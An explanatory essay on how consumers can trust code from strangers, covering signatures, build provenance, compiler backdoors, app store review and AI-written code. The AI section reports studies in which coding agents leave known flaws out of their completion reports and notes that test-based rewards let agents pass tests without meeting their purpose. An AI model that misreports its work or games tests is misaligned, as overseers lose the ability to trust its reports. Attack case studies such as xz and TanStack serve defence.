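# Trusting code from strangers: signatures, app stores, type checkers, proofs and smart contracts, and what they suggest for AI-written code

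## What does it take to trust code written by someone else?

Almost every computer runs programs whose authors its owner has never met. Phones download apps, browsers run scripts from web pages, and companies' software uses packages from public registries. Blockchains execute smart contracts, which are programs stored on the chain that hold and move assets according to their code. In each case, a code producer supplies a program, and a code consumer has to decide whether to run it. The producer may be a person, a company or an AI system. The consumer is often software, such as a browser, that has a fraction of a second to decide.

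The decision to run someone else's program matters because the program acts with the consumer's own permissions, so it can usually read any file the consumer can read and send it anywhere the consumer could. The producer may be dishonest, or honest but careless, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The consumer can set a safety policy, which is a set of rules that any accepted program must obey (for instance, that it touches only its own memory), and then ask for evidence. The evidence can concern who made the program, what reviews or tests found, what a checker can establish about every possible run, or what a sandbox will prevent regardless of what the code contains.

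The ten lines below are in C, a language common in operating systems and network software. They copy a message into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory.

```c
char buffer[64];
int store(const char *msg, int len)
{
    int i = 0;
    while (i < len) {
        buffer[i] = msg[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return i;
}
```

The buffer has 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. The caller passes in a message and its length, and the loop copies one character at a time. The function never checks the length against 64, so the last character of a 65-character message goes into `buffer[64]`, memory that belongs to something else. A stranger who chooses the message also chooses what is written there, and attackers use such overflows to break into systems, as the New York Times reporter Cade Metz explains. The function lacks memory safety, the guarantee that a program accesses memory only where and when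 it is allowed to.

### The ten lines under each kind of evidence

Suppose the function arrives in a signed package. The producer has used a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and a signing certificate ties the matching public key to a named party. The consumer can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of where, when and from which source someone built the package. Both help protect against an impostor who swaps the file in transit. Neither reveals that the function lacks the comparison with 64, because a faulty file can be signed and delivered unchanged.

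A reviewer who knows C will probably spot the fault in ten lines, but is less likely to when those lines sit among ten thousand. Tests can miss it too. Messages of 5, 20 and 64 characters all come through correctly, and a message of 65 may seem to as well, because the extra character can land in memory that the program is not using at that moment. A tester can't try every message, because with 256 possible values for each character, there are 256<sup>64</sup>, or about 10<sup>154</sup>, different messages of exactly 64 characters. Only the length matters in this function, so one well-chosen test, such as a very long message, would probably expose the fault. But the tester knows that from understanding the code, not from running the tests.

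A checker works from the text of the program and tries to establish something about all its runs at once. It turns the line that writes to the buffer into a proof obligation, a logical formula that has to be true if the program is to obey the rule. The write is legal when 0 ≤ i < 64. The loop condition guarantees i < len at that point. That i is never negative is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step: i begins at 0 and only grows. The obligation is therefore, for all whole numbers i and len:

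> if 0 ≤ i and i < len, then 0 ≤ i and i < 64

The checker passes this obligation to an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether any values satisfy a formula over numbers, arrays and the like. The solver searches for values that break the obligation and returns a concrete case for the programmer to examine, such as i = 64 and len = 65. If the programmer changes the loop condition to `i < len && i < 64`, the obligation holds for all values, and the function cannot write outside the buffer, whatever the message's length or content. Reading also requires that `msg` point to at least `len` readable characters. A C pointer carries no length, so the checker cannot prove this from the function alone and must require every caller to guarantee it.

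The repaired function is still not right. It cuts long messages short, so an 80-character payment instruction whose last word is "cancelled" ends up in the buffer without that word. Memory safety does not cover this. A consumer who cares about it needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do: for example, copy the whole message and return its length if it fits, and otherwise leave the buffer alone and return −1. A proof against that statement would establish functional correctness, the property that a program computes what its specification lays down, and for the repaired function no such proof exists. (The specification may itself be wrong, in which case the proof is of the wrong thing.)

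A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, say to one folder and no network, without examining its code. If the original function runs in a sandbox, an over-long message still corrupts the program's memory, and a skilled attacker may still take the program over. The attacker can then reach only that folder, but if it holds the messages, the attacker gets them. The consumer learns nothing about the fault, except perhaps from a crash.

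Each of these guarantees depends on things it does not check, which together are usually called the trusted base. For a signature, the trusted base includes the safekeeping of the secret key. For a sandbox, it includes the operating system and the processor that enforce the limits. For a checker that reads source code, it includes the checker and the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions after the check.

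### Why a sound checker rejects good programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program follows a given rule about what it computes. The only exceptions are trivial rules, which either every program follows or none does. The proof of this result, known as Rice's theorem, relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be undecidable.

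The same argument works for stray writes. Given any program P and input x, we can build a program Q that first runs P on x, inside an interpreter that keeps P's own writes harmless, and then writes to `buffer[64]`. Q breaks the rule if and only if P stops on x. A perfect checker applied to Q would determine whether P stops on x, which no program can do in general. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has only finitely many states, but checking them one by one is impractical because a 64-character buffer alone has about 10<sup>154</sup> of them.

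A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule, and complete if it accepts every program that obeys it. A checker that always finishes cannot be both. Many bug-finding tools give up soundness, which is reasonable when programmers are looking for their own mistakes. A consumer of a stranger's code wants soundness, even though it means rejecting some good programs, because a dishonest producer will search for a bad program that the checker accepts.

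The original ten lines are harmless in a program whose only call passes a 12-character date, yet a checker that examines one function at a time will reject them. A more extreme example is a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2, and writes to `buffer[64]` if it finds them. The program never breaks the rule because no such numbers exist, but to accept it, a checker would need Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians about 350 years to prove. Programmers seldom write such programs. For them, incompleteness is mostly an irritation, in which the checker rejects a loop they know is safe and they add a comparison to make its safety plain.

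### Finding a proof and checking one

Despite Rice's theorem, a checker can confirm that a program is safe if someone supplies the reasons. In the repaired function, the reason is one line, the invariant that i is never negative. Given that line, the checker has to confirm three facts: the invariant is true when i is 0, adding 1 to i keeps it true, and together with the loop condition it puts i between 0 and 63. Without the line, the checker has to find the invariant among infinitely many candidates. For large programs, the right invariants can run to many pages, and finding them is most of the work. Experts who verify software by hand need years for it, according to Metz.

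In arithmetic, too, an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. A program checks a proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so the work grows roughly with the length of the proof, whereas the search for a proof has no comparable limit.

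The finder of a proof can be untrusted because the proof can be checked separately. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, people or machines write proofs, and a small component called the proof kernel checks every step. The proof may come from a professor, a buggy search program or a malicious producer. If a step does not follow, a correct kernel rejects it, so a bad finder can do no worse than fail to produce a valid proof. The consumer still has to trust the kernel and make sure that the proof is of the right statement. An SMT solver that answers "yes" without a proof is weaker in this respect, because the consumer has to trust the entire solver, which is large and intricate.

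A proof certificate is data supplied with a program or an answer that lets a small checker confirm a stated property without anyone having to trust the supplier. It differs from a signing certificate, which identifies the signer and has no bearing on what the code does. Proof-carrying code is based on the idea of sending a program together with a proof certificate.

### AI systems as code producers

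AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, if the companies' own figures are right. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. It also reported that the average volume of code per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times that of 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a contribution, and Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that engineers reviewed the result,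 according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. In a Sonar survey cited in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

If the 45-fold figure is roughly right, ordinary review cannot have kept up. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading a colleague's code would now need 45 hours a day to read all of it at the same speed. According to Business Standard's account of the filing, Claude also does some of the reviewing.

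How often such code is insecure depends heavily on which tasks are examined. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit a project and run commands in it, on 186 features of open-source projects. Human programmers had left a security flaw in each feature that someone later fixed. The agents had to write each feature again from a description that did not mention security. The best combination, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was also secure in 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. This is good evidence that code can pass its functional tests and still be insecure. It is not evidence that agents do worse than people, because the tasks were chosen from cases where human programmers had written insecure code. The model is also several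 generations old.

Newer models still have this problem. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects, at places that once had a memory-safety flaw. One example is a missing bounds check, the same fault as in the ten lines above. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that withstood the known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe, and in 42% when it was not. The average gap across the five models was 35.4 percentage points, and a general reminder about security narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results don't give a general error rate, because the 20 places were chosen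 for their past flaws. A count by Schreiber and Tippe, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), comes closer to one. It found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files on the code-hosting site GitHub that were attributable to AI tools. Google claims that several of its teams shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors using its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

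None of this settles whether AI-written code is worse than the human average, but there is a case for treating AI systems as a less-trusted source even if it isn't. People trust a named colleague because they have known them for years and because the colleague has something to lose, whereas a new model has no such record and nothing obvious to lose. Zhao and colleagues also note that some developers train coding agents with test results as the reward. This rewards an agent for passing a test even when its code doesn't do what the test was meant to check. Anthropic begins its list of risks to investors by admitting that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

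An agent's report on its own work is also weak evidence. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But in the reports they wrote on finishing the task, Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra had never mentioned it.

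## What do a signature and a build record show about a software package?

The ten-line function from the previous section would normally reach its users inside a package, a file that bundles code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. If the producer signs the package, the consumer gets evidence about where it came from. The signature is mathematically strong, and attackers usually target a person or machine authorized to sign rather than try to break the signature itself.

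### Signing a file and checking the signature

The producer first computes a hash of the file, a short number that depends on every bit of it. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. Changing a single character in the file gives a very different hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The producer then signs the hash with a private key. In the RSA scheme, a key pair consists of a number n, a public exponent e and a private exponent d. The signature on a hash h is s = h<sup>d</sup> mod n, the remainder when h<sup>d</sup> is divided by n, and anyone can check that s<sup>e</sup> mod n gives h again. Take the toy values n = 3233, e = 17 and d = 2753. The hash 2790 then has the signature 65, and the check is that 65<sup>17</sup> leaves a remainder of 2790. A forger who wanted to work out d from e would need the factors of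 n, which are 61 and 53. They are easy to find for 3,233, but nobody knows how to find them for the numbers in real keys, which have 600 digits or more. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

The consumer computes the hash of the downloaded file, applies the public key to the signature and compares the results. A signing certificate identifies the key's owner. A certificate authority issues and signs it after checking the producer's identity. Another authority usually certifies the first, and the chain ends at one of a list of root certificates that the maker of the consumer's operating system installed in advance. The trusted base therefore includes every authority on that list, since a careless one could issue a certificate in somebody else's name. For Mac software from outside its store, Apple adds a malware scan called notarization.

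If a thief gets the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate by putting it on a public list. Revocation is weak protection in practice, because the consumer's software has to fetch the list, and many programs accept the file if they get no response. It also comes only after someone notices the theft. The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys stolen from two hardware companies, and the authority revoked the first of those certificates in 2010, after researchers found the worm.

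### Public logs and build records

A thief can also use a stolen key in secret, for instance to sign a doctored update for one victim. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list of signatures that its operator can only add to, and a consumer's software can refuse any signature missing from it. Producers can watch the log for signatures they never made. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Outsiders can record that value, so the operator cannot remove an entry unnoticed. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, because 2<sup>30</sup> is roughly a billion.

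Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, combines such a log with certificates that last about ten minutes. Many projects build their packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's machines. A build job there can request a token, a short signed statement identifying the job's repository and script. The job creates a new key pair and sends the token and public key to Sigstore, which issues a certificate for that repository and script. The job then signs the package, records the signature in the log, and deletes the private key.

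npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts the same kind of token in place of a password, an arrangement known as trusted publishing. The maintainers tell npm once which repository and script may publish their package, and no longer have to keep a long-lived password where a thief might find it. GitHub, which runs npm, considers getting rid of such passwords the most important single step a project can take against attacks of this kind.

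The build job can also produce a provenance attestation, a record of how the package was built. An industry framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades builds by how far a consumer can rely on that record. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exist. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs it. SLSA (2026) explains that this stops an attacker who registers an impostor package but cannot produce a record from the genuine repository. The consumer must still trust every developer who can influence the build. At Level 3 the build service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing credentials. Even then, the record shows only that the service faithfully built the package from its source, which may be malicious.

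### Repeating the build, and Thompson's compiler

A consumer who doubts the build service can rely on someone else to repeat the build and compare the results. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always gives the same package, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they record trivial details, such as the time of day, the folder name or the order in which the disk listed the files. Once developers have removed these details, independent rebuilders can compare hashes, and an attacker who controls one build machine has to control the others as well to avoid detection.

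Debian, a large Linux distribution, has worked since 2013 to make its packages build identically every time. Its testers build each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and for several years more than nine in ten packages have come out identical. Rebuilding the exact files that users download is harder because it requires the original version of every tool used in the build. Debian's public results for this are more recent.

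Rebuilders who all use the same compiler can still agree on a bad package. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a C compiler in two ways. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson installed the altered compiler and then removed the alterations from the source. Anyone who used the installed compiler to compile the clean compiler source got another altered compiler, which also added the secret password to every login program it compiled. Neither alteration appeared in any source code on the machine, so a reviewer could not find them by reading it.

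David A. Wheeler proposed an answer in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code, and A was made by compiling S with A itself. Wheeler compiles S with a second, independent compiler, T. The result, A₁, is not bit-for-bit identical to A because T generates different machine instructions, but it should behave exactly as S prescribes. He then compiles S with A₁ to get A₂. If A is a faithful build of S, A and A₁ behave alike, so compiling S with either one produces the same file, and A₂ is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trap, A₂ lacks it, and the two files differ.

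T may be slow, and may even contain a backdoor, as long as compiling S doesn't trigger it. The compiler being tested must be deterministic, or a harmless difference will look like an attack. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but a backdoor written openly into S would still pass, so someone has to read S to find it.

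### Three attacks through trusted sources

In March 2024, releases of xz, a compression library found on most Linux systems, contained a backdoor despite carrying a maintainer's valid signature. Andres Freund (2024) disclosed on March 29, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that the release archives of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained code that interfered with ssh, the standard tool for logging in to a remote machine. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but part of the code that activated it was only in the archives. That part took effect only when someone built a Debian or RPM package (the formats of the main Linux distributions) on a 64-bit Intel-type machine.

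According to Tukaani, the project that maintains xz, a co-maintainer who went by the name Jia Tan had created and signed both archives, so the signatures were genuine. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that the xz package in Fedora, another Linux distribution, had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. Revoking the key could not have helped beforehand either, because nobody had stolen it. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces the attack to a long campaign to pressure the original maintainer into handing over access.

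Freund caught the backdoor because logins were slow. In his test, a refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A reproducible build would not have caught it if the rebuilders had started from the same archive, since they would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra lines, and the survey lists unreproducible archives as a contributing factor. The damage was limited because, as Freund noted, the two backdoored versions had mostly reached pre-release Linux distributions.

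Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm, moved through npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on September 16, including some from the security company CrowdStrike that were briefly infected. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number at over 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub had traced the attack to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*.

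npm signs every package it distributes, so its signature would also have been valid on an infected one. That signature only shows that the file came from npm. Provenance attestations are a different matter, because a thief who publishes from another machine with a stolen password cannot produce one from the genuine repository. A consumer who knew that a package normally carried an attestation could have taken its absence as a warning. It is unclear how many of the 500 packages had such a history. The alarm came from outside: someone notified GitHub on September 14, and GitHub then removed the packages. That month, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* promised stricter authentication and more use of trusted publishing.

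The next large attack used trusted publishing itself. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites, within six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and a script that measures package sizes automatically built the proposal without a maintainer's approval. Code in the proposal put altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that later builds reuse. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

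Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, harmless change. This started the release script, which restored the cache. The attacker's code then ran, read the publishing token from the build machine's memory and sent the packages directly to npm. The attacker needed no stored password because the build service had created a valid token during the run. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the release script was unchanged.

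These packages carried valid attestations. According to SLSA, the records named the right repository, script and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. Several reports rated the records Level 3, but SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the attack. SLSA has an interest in that distinction, but it is real, because the Level 3 rules forbid one build from planting false entries in another's cache. SLSA also concedes that a consumer who checked for the expected builder, repository and script would have accepted the malicious packages.

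Outside researchers caught the attack by examining the packages. TanStack says this took about 20 minutes, although its own timeline puts the first public report about half an hour after the first malicious package appeared. It also admits to some luck, because the malware broke the project's tests. Both release runs failed while new packages were appearing, and according to SLSA, an alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes. A rebuild on clean, separate machines would also have produced a visibly different package. By the time the attack was caught, the worm was spreading, and it eventually reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), from the monitoring company Grafana Labs, describes a ransom attack that followed. Grafana Labs says that attack stayed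 within its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

GitHub has since changed several defaults. Build jobs with untrusted triggers can no longer write to the shared cache, and npm's version 12 no longer runs a package's scripts during installation unless the user approves them. Maintainers can also require a person to approve every release with a second login factor. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a routine new version. Three days would have been enough for TanStack, but the xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks. The delay also helps only if someone else inspects the package in the meantime. npm scans every version for malware, but a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it, and according to GitHub more than 30,000 packages arrive each day, hundreds of which contain malicious code.

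### Who signs for a model's output?

Signatures and build records show where a package came from and how it was produced, but they don't reveal whether the publisher has turned malicious or an intruder has taken over the process. For AI-written code, the signer is usually the person or company that publishes the package, because the model has no signing key. As with other code, their signature shows that they released the file, not that any of them read it. If a coding agent is allowed to start the release script itself, the package can carry a valid signature and attestation even though no person has looked at the code.

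The author name on a commit (a recorded change to the code) doesn't show who made it, because Git, the system that records such changes, lets anyone enter any name. In the TanStack case, the attacker's commit carried the name "claude" and an invented address, but it had nothing to do with Anthropic's model.

A provenance record could show how an AI model contributed to a package. The Source Track in version 1.2 of the SLSA framework already covers which identities took part in a change and whether it met the project's review requirements. A project could add the model and its version, the instructions it received, the tools it could use and the person who approved the result. These details would be most useful after someone finds a fault. If researchers learned that one model tended to copy unsafe code, as Sun and colleagues found for several, consumers could look up which packages contained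 that model's work.

Consumers would find such a record hard to check, though. A rebuilder can confirm that a package came from its source code, but not that the source code came from a given model and prompt, because the same prompt usually produces different code each time. A comparison like Wheeler's fails for a similar reason, since two models will write different programs even if nobody has tampered with either. A model's provider could sign its output, but the signature would stop matching as soon as a developer edited a line. For now, disclosure is mostly voluntary. SLSA's article on the TanStack attack, for example, ends with a note that Claude helped to write the article.

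AI systems have also made possible an attack that signatures don't prevent. A model sometimes writes code that calls for a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models called for were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers also took prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time, so an attacker can predict which ones to register.

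These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. An agent that tries to install its packages will also notice when one does not exist, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds. In December 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered one such name, `huggingface-cli`, as an empty package, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

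An attacker who registers an invented package name is its rightful owner, so they can sign the package and build it on a Level 3 service, and every statement in the attestation will be true. Level 2 exposes an impostor because the consumer can compare against the genuine package's repository, but no genuine package exists for an invented name. A list of approved packages would stop the installation, and the package's age and history would at least give the consumer a reason to hesitate.

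## What does an app store check, and what gets past it?

An app store inspects a program before users can install it, a step that signatures and build records lack. Apple's App Store and Google Play, the main stores for iPhones and Android phones, also check who the developer is and can withdraw an app later. The phone's operating system limits what the app can access, which helps when the inspection misses something.

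### One app's path to a phone

Suppose a developer has written a calculator that also converts currencies, so it fetches exchange rates from a server. To submit it to Apple, the developer must prove their identity and join a program that costs $99 a year. Google charges a one-time fee of $25, asks for similar proof, and requires new individual developers to have at least 12 people test the app for 14 days. A dishonest developer with genuine documents can pass these checks, but if the store later closes the account, it at least knows whom to keep out.

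The store's software then analyzes the uploaded file. Static analysis examines the app without running it, and can list the system functions the app calls, recognize known malware and spot close copies of other apps. Dynamic analysis runs the app on a test device and records what it does, such as which servers it contacts. Static analysis covers code that a test run never reaches, but often can't determine what that code would do. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and it continues to check apps after publication.

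At Apple, a person also opens the calculator, tries it, and compares it with its description and the store's rules, which cover privacy, payments and content as well as security. Reviewers work from the finished app, not its source code, so they would probably learn of a fault like the one in the ten-line function only if the app crashed. They also have little time. Apple said around 2021 that it had about 500 reviewers. If it still has that many, the 9.1 million submissions it reports for 2025 come to about 73 per reviewer per working day, or under seven minutes each. (Software may settle some of them without much human effort.)

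Once the app passes, the store signs it, and the phone checks the signature before installing it. The app runs in a sandbox with its own storage area and can't read other apps' files. It needs the user's permission to access anything sensitive outside the sandbox, such as photos, contacts or the microphone. A calculator that asks for the contact list should make its user suspicious. But a permission doesn't control what the app does with the data. A photo editor that is allowed to read photos can also copy them to a server.

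If the calculator later turns out to be harmful, the store can remove it and close the developer's account. This stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place. Play Protect, the malware scanner built into most Android phones, can disable or delete them. Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008 that Apple had a way to disable installed iPhone apps remotely.

Notarization, Apple's check on Mac software from outside its store, is much lighter than App Store review. The developer signs the program and uploads it, and Apple's software scans it for known malicious content and signing errors, usually within minutes. No person tries the program or checks whether it does what its website promises. A notarized program doesn't have to run in the sandbox required for App Store apps, so it can usually reach more of the user's files. If Apple later learns that the program is malicious, it can revoke the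 approval, and Macs will then refuse to open the program.

### What the companies' own figures measure

Apple and Google both publish annual counts. The latest, for 2025, are in Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and Google's safety summary.

| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | over 9.1 million | no figure |
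| Rejected or blocked | over 2 million submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | over 80,000 |
| Developer enrollments refused | over 138,000 | no figure |
| Removed for changing after review | nearly 59,000 apps | no figure |

Apple rejected about 22% of submissions, but many of the rejections had little to do with security. The company lists over 443,000 submissions with privacy violations and over 371,000 that copied other apps, were spam or misled users, compared with about 22,000 that had hidden or undocumented features. Apple's total isn't comparable with Google's, because Apple counts submissions, including updates, and Google counts apps.

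No outsider has audited these figures, and a count of blocked apps doesn't show how many bad ones a store missed. Google would report 1.75 million blocked apps if it had caught 90% of 1.94 million bad ones and missed about 190,000, or if it had caught half of 3.5 million and missed 1.75 million. The count rose from 2.28 million in 2023 to 2.36 million in 2024, then fell to 1.75 million in 2025, according to heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*. Google credits its preventive measures for the fall, but the number would also fall if attackers had become better at avoiding detection.

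Apple's 59,000 removals are more informative because reviewers had approved those apps. The figure is a lower bound on one kind of miss, since Apple can count only the apps it later caught.

### XcodeGhost and SparkCat

In the largest known failure of Apple's review, honest developers submitted infected apps without knowing it. In 2015, many programmers in China downloaded Xcode, the package containing Apple's compiler and other development tools, from local file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow. Some copies contained an extra file that the tools built into every app. The infected apps, including a version of the messaging app WeChat, sent details about the phone to a server and could receive instructions from it. According to internal Apple emails released during its 2021 trial against Epic Games, the attack affected more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users.

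The malware, which researchers called XcodeGhost, resembled Thompson's compiler attack in that the developers' source code was clean. Their identities and signatures were also genuine. Apple's reviewers received the malicious code as part of each infected app, but they probably missed it because it collected much the same data as ordinary advertising and analytics libraries. The sandbox kept the infected apps from reaching other apps' files, and Apple said it had no evidence that anyone had used the code to do harm.

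Permissions gave less protection against SparkCat, malware that the security company Kaspersky found in both stores in early 2025. It searched users' photos for pictures of recovery phrases, the lists of words that give access to a cryptocurrency wallet, and sent any it found to the attackers. Infected apps on Google Play had more than 242,000 downloads. One of them, a food-delivery app, asked for access to photos when the user opened a support chat, where people often send pictures. Kaspersky couldn't tell whether the developers of the infected apps added the code themselves or received it in a component from someone else.

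### Apps that change after review

A reviewer sees what an app does during review, but the developer can make it do something else afterwards. Tielei Wang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology showed this in *Jekyll on iOS* (2013). After Apple approved their app, they sent it a message that made it run parts of its own code in an order that hadn't occurred during review. The app could then post messages and take photos without the user's knowledge. This would have been hard to catch by reading the code, because no single part of it contained the harmful behavior. The researchers withdrew the app within minutes, and only they had installed it.

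Most apps that change after review don't need such an elaborate method. The currency calculator gets exchange rates from its server, and the reply could include a value that makes it show a fake bank login. During review, the server sends a harmless value. Static analysis might find the hidden login screen, but if the calculator displays web pages, the developer can put the login page on the server instead of in the app.

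More generally, what an app does depends on its code P and the data x that its server sends. Reviewers see P with the data sent during review, but the developer can send different data after approval. If P contains an interpreter, a component that carries out instructions supplied as data, x can be an entire new program. Inspecting P then reveals about as much about that program as inspecting a web browser reveals about the pages it will open. A sound checker could consider every possible x, but it would have to reject the app if any x led to a forbidden action, so it would reject browsers too. The sandbox and the permissions are the only limits that hold for every x.

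Notarization has the same weakness. In December 2025 the security company Jamf described a notarized Mac program that installed MacSync, malware that steals passwords and other data. The program Apple had scanned was mainly a downloader. When the user opened it, it fetched a script from a server and ran it. Apple revoked the certificate after Jamf reported it.

Both stores respond with rules on downloaded code. Apple's guidelines forbid an app to download or run code that introduces or changes features. Google Play bars apps from downloading executable code from outside the store, except for code that runs in an interpreter with limited access to the phone, such as JavaScript on a web page. Many apps consist partly of web pages and depend on an exception like this. The iPhone enforces part of Apple's rule by refusing to run machine instructions without a valid signature. Neither the rule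 nor the signature check stops the calculator from misusing code that was already in it, so the store has to notice the change and remove the app.

### Google's identity requirement outside its store

Android users can also install apps from websites and other stores (sideloading). Google announced in August 2025 that developers of these apps would have to verify their identity and register their apps. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Google would confirm who the developer was without reviewing the app. The rule was meant to make it harder for developers to return quickly with another malicious app after Google had taken one down.

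Android developer verification opened to all developers in March 2026. The requirement took effect on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026). Google had planned to cover every app installed on certified devices in those countries, but the first phase covers only participating stores, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). The seven participating stores include Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and will reach all installation sources over several months, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). By Google's count, registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs.

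In February 2026, 54 organizations, including the Tor Project and the Free Software Foundation, asked Google to withdraw the rule. Their letter, Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), objects that developers who don't use Google's services would still need its permission to reach users, and that Google could disable any app for any reason. It also warns of a database of all Android developers, including activists in countries that criminalize their work. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid, a nonprofit store for open-source apps, had warned that the rule could end the project. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, fears that the rule could help Google protect its store's monopoly, and notes that Google announced the rule while fighting a court order to open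 Android to rival stores.

Google has made two concessions. Students and hobbyists can share an app on up to 50 devices (originally 20) without a fee or government ID. Users can still install unregistered apps after a one-time procedure in which they turn on a developer setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, according to Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. People who connect the phone to a computer and use Android's debugging tool can avoid the wait.

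The letter argues that the sandbox, permissions, warnings and Play Protect are enough. Google replies that scammers stay on the phone with their victims and talk them through disabling these protections, and that the restart and the wait interrupt the call. This is a good argument for the delay, since a warning does little for someone a scammer is coaching to ignore it. It is a weaker argument for collecting developers' identities, because Google could impose the same delay on apps that request sensitive permissions, and Play Protect already blocks some installations on that basis.

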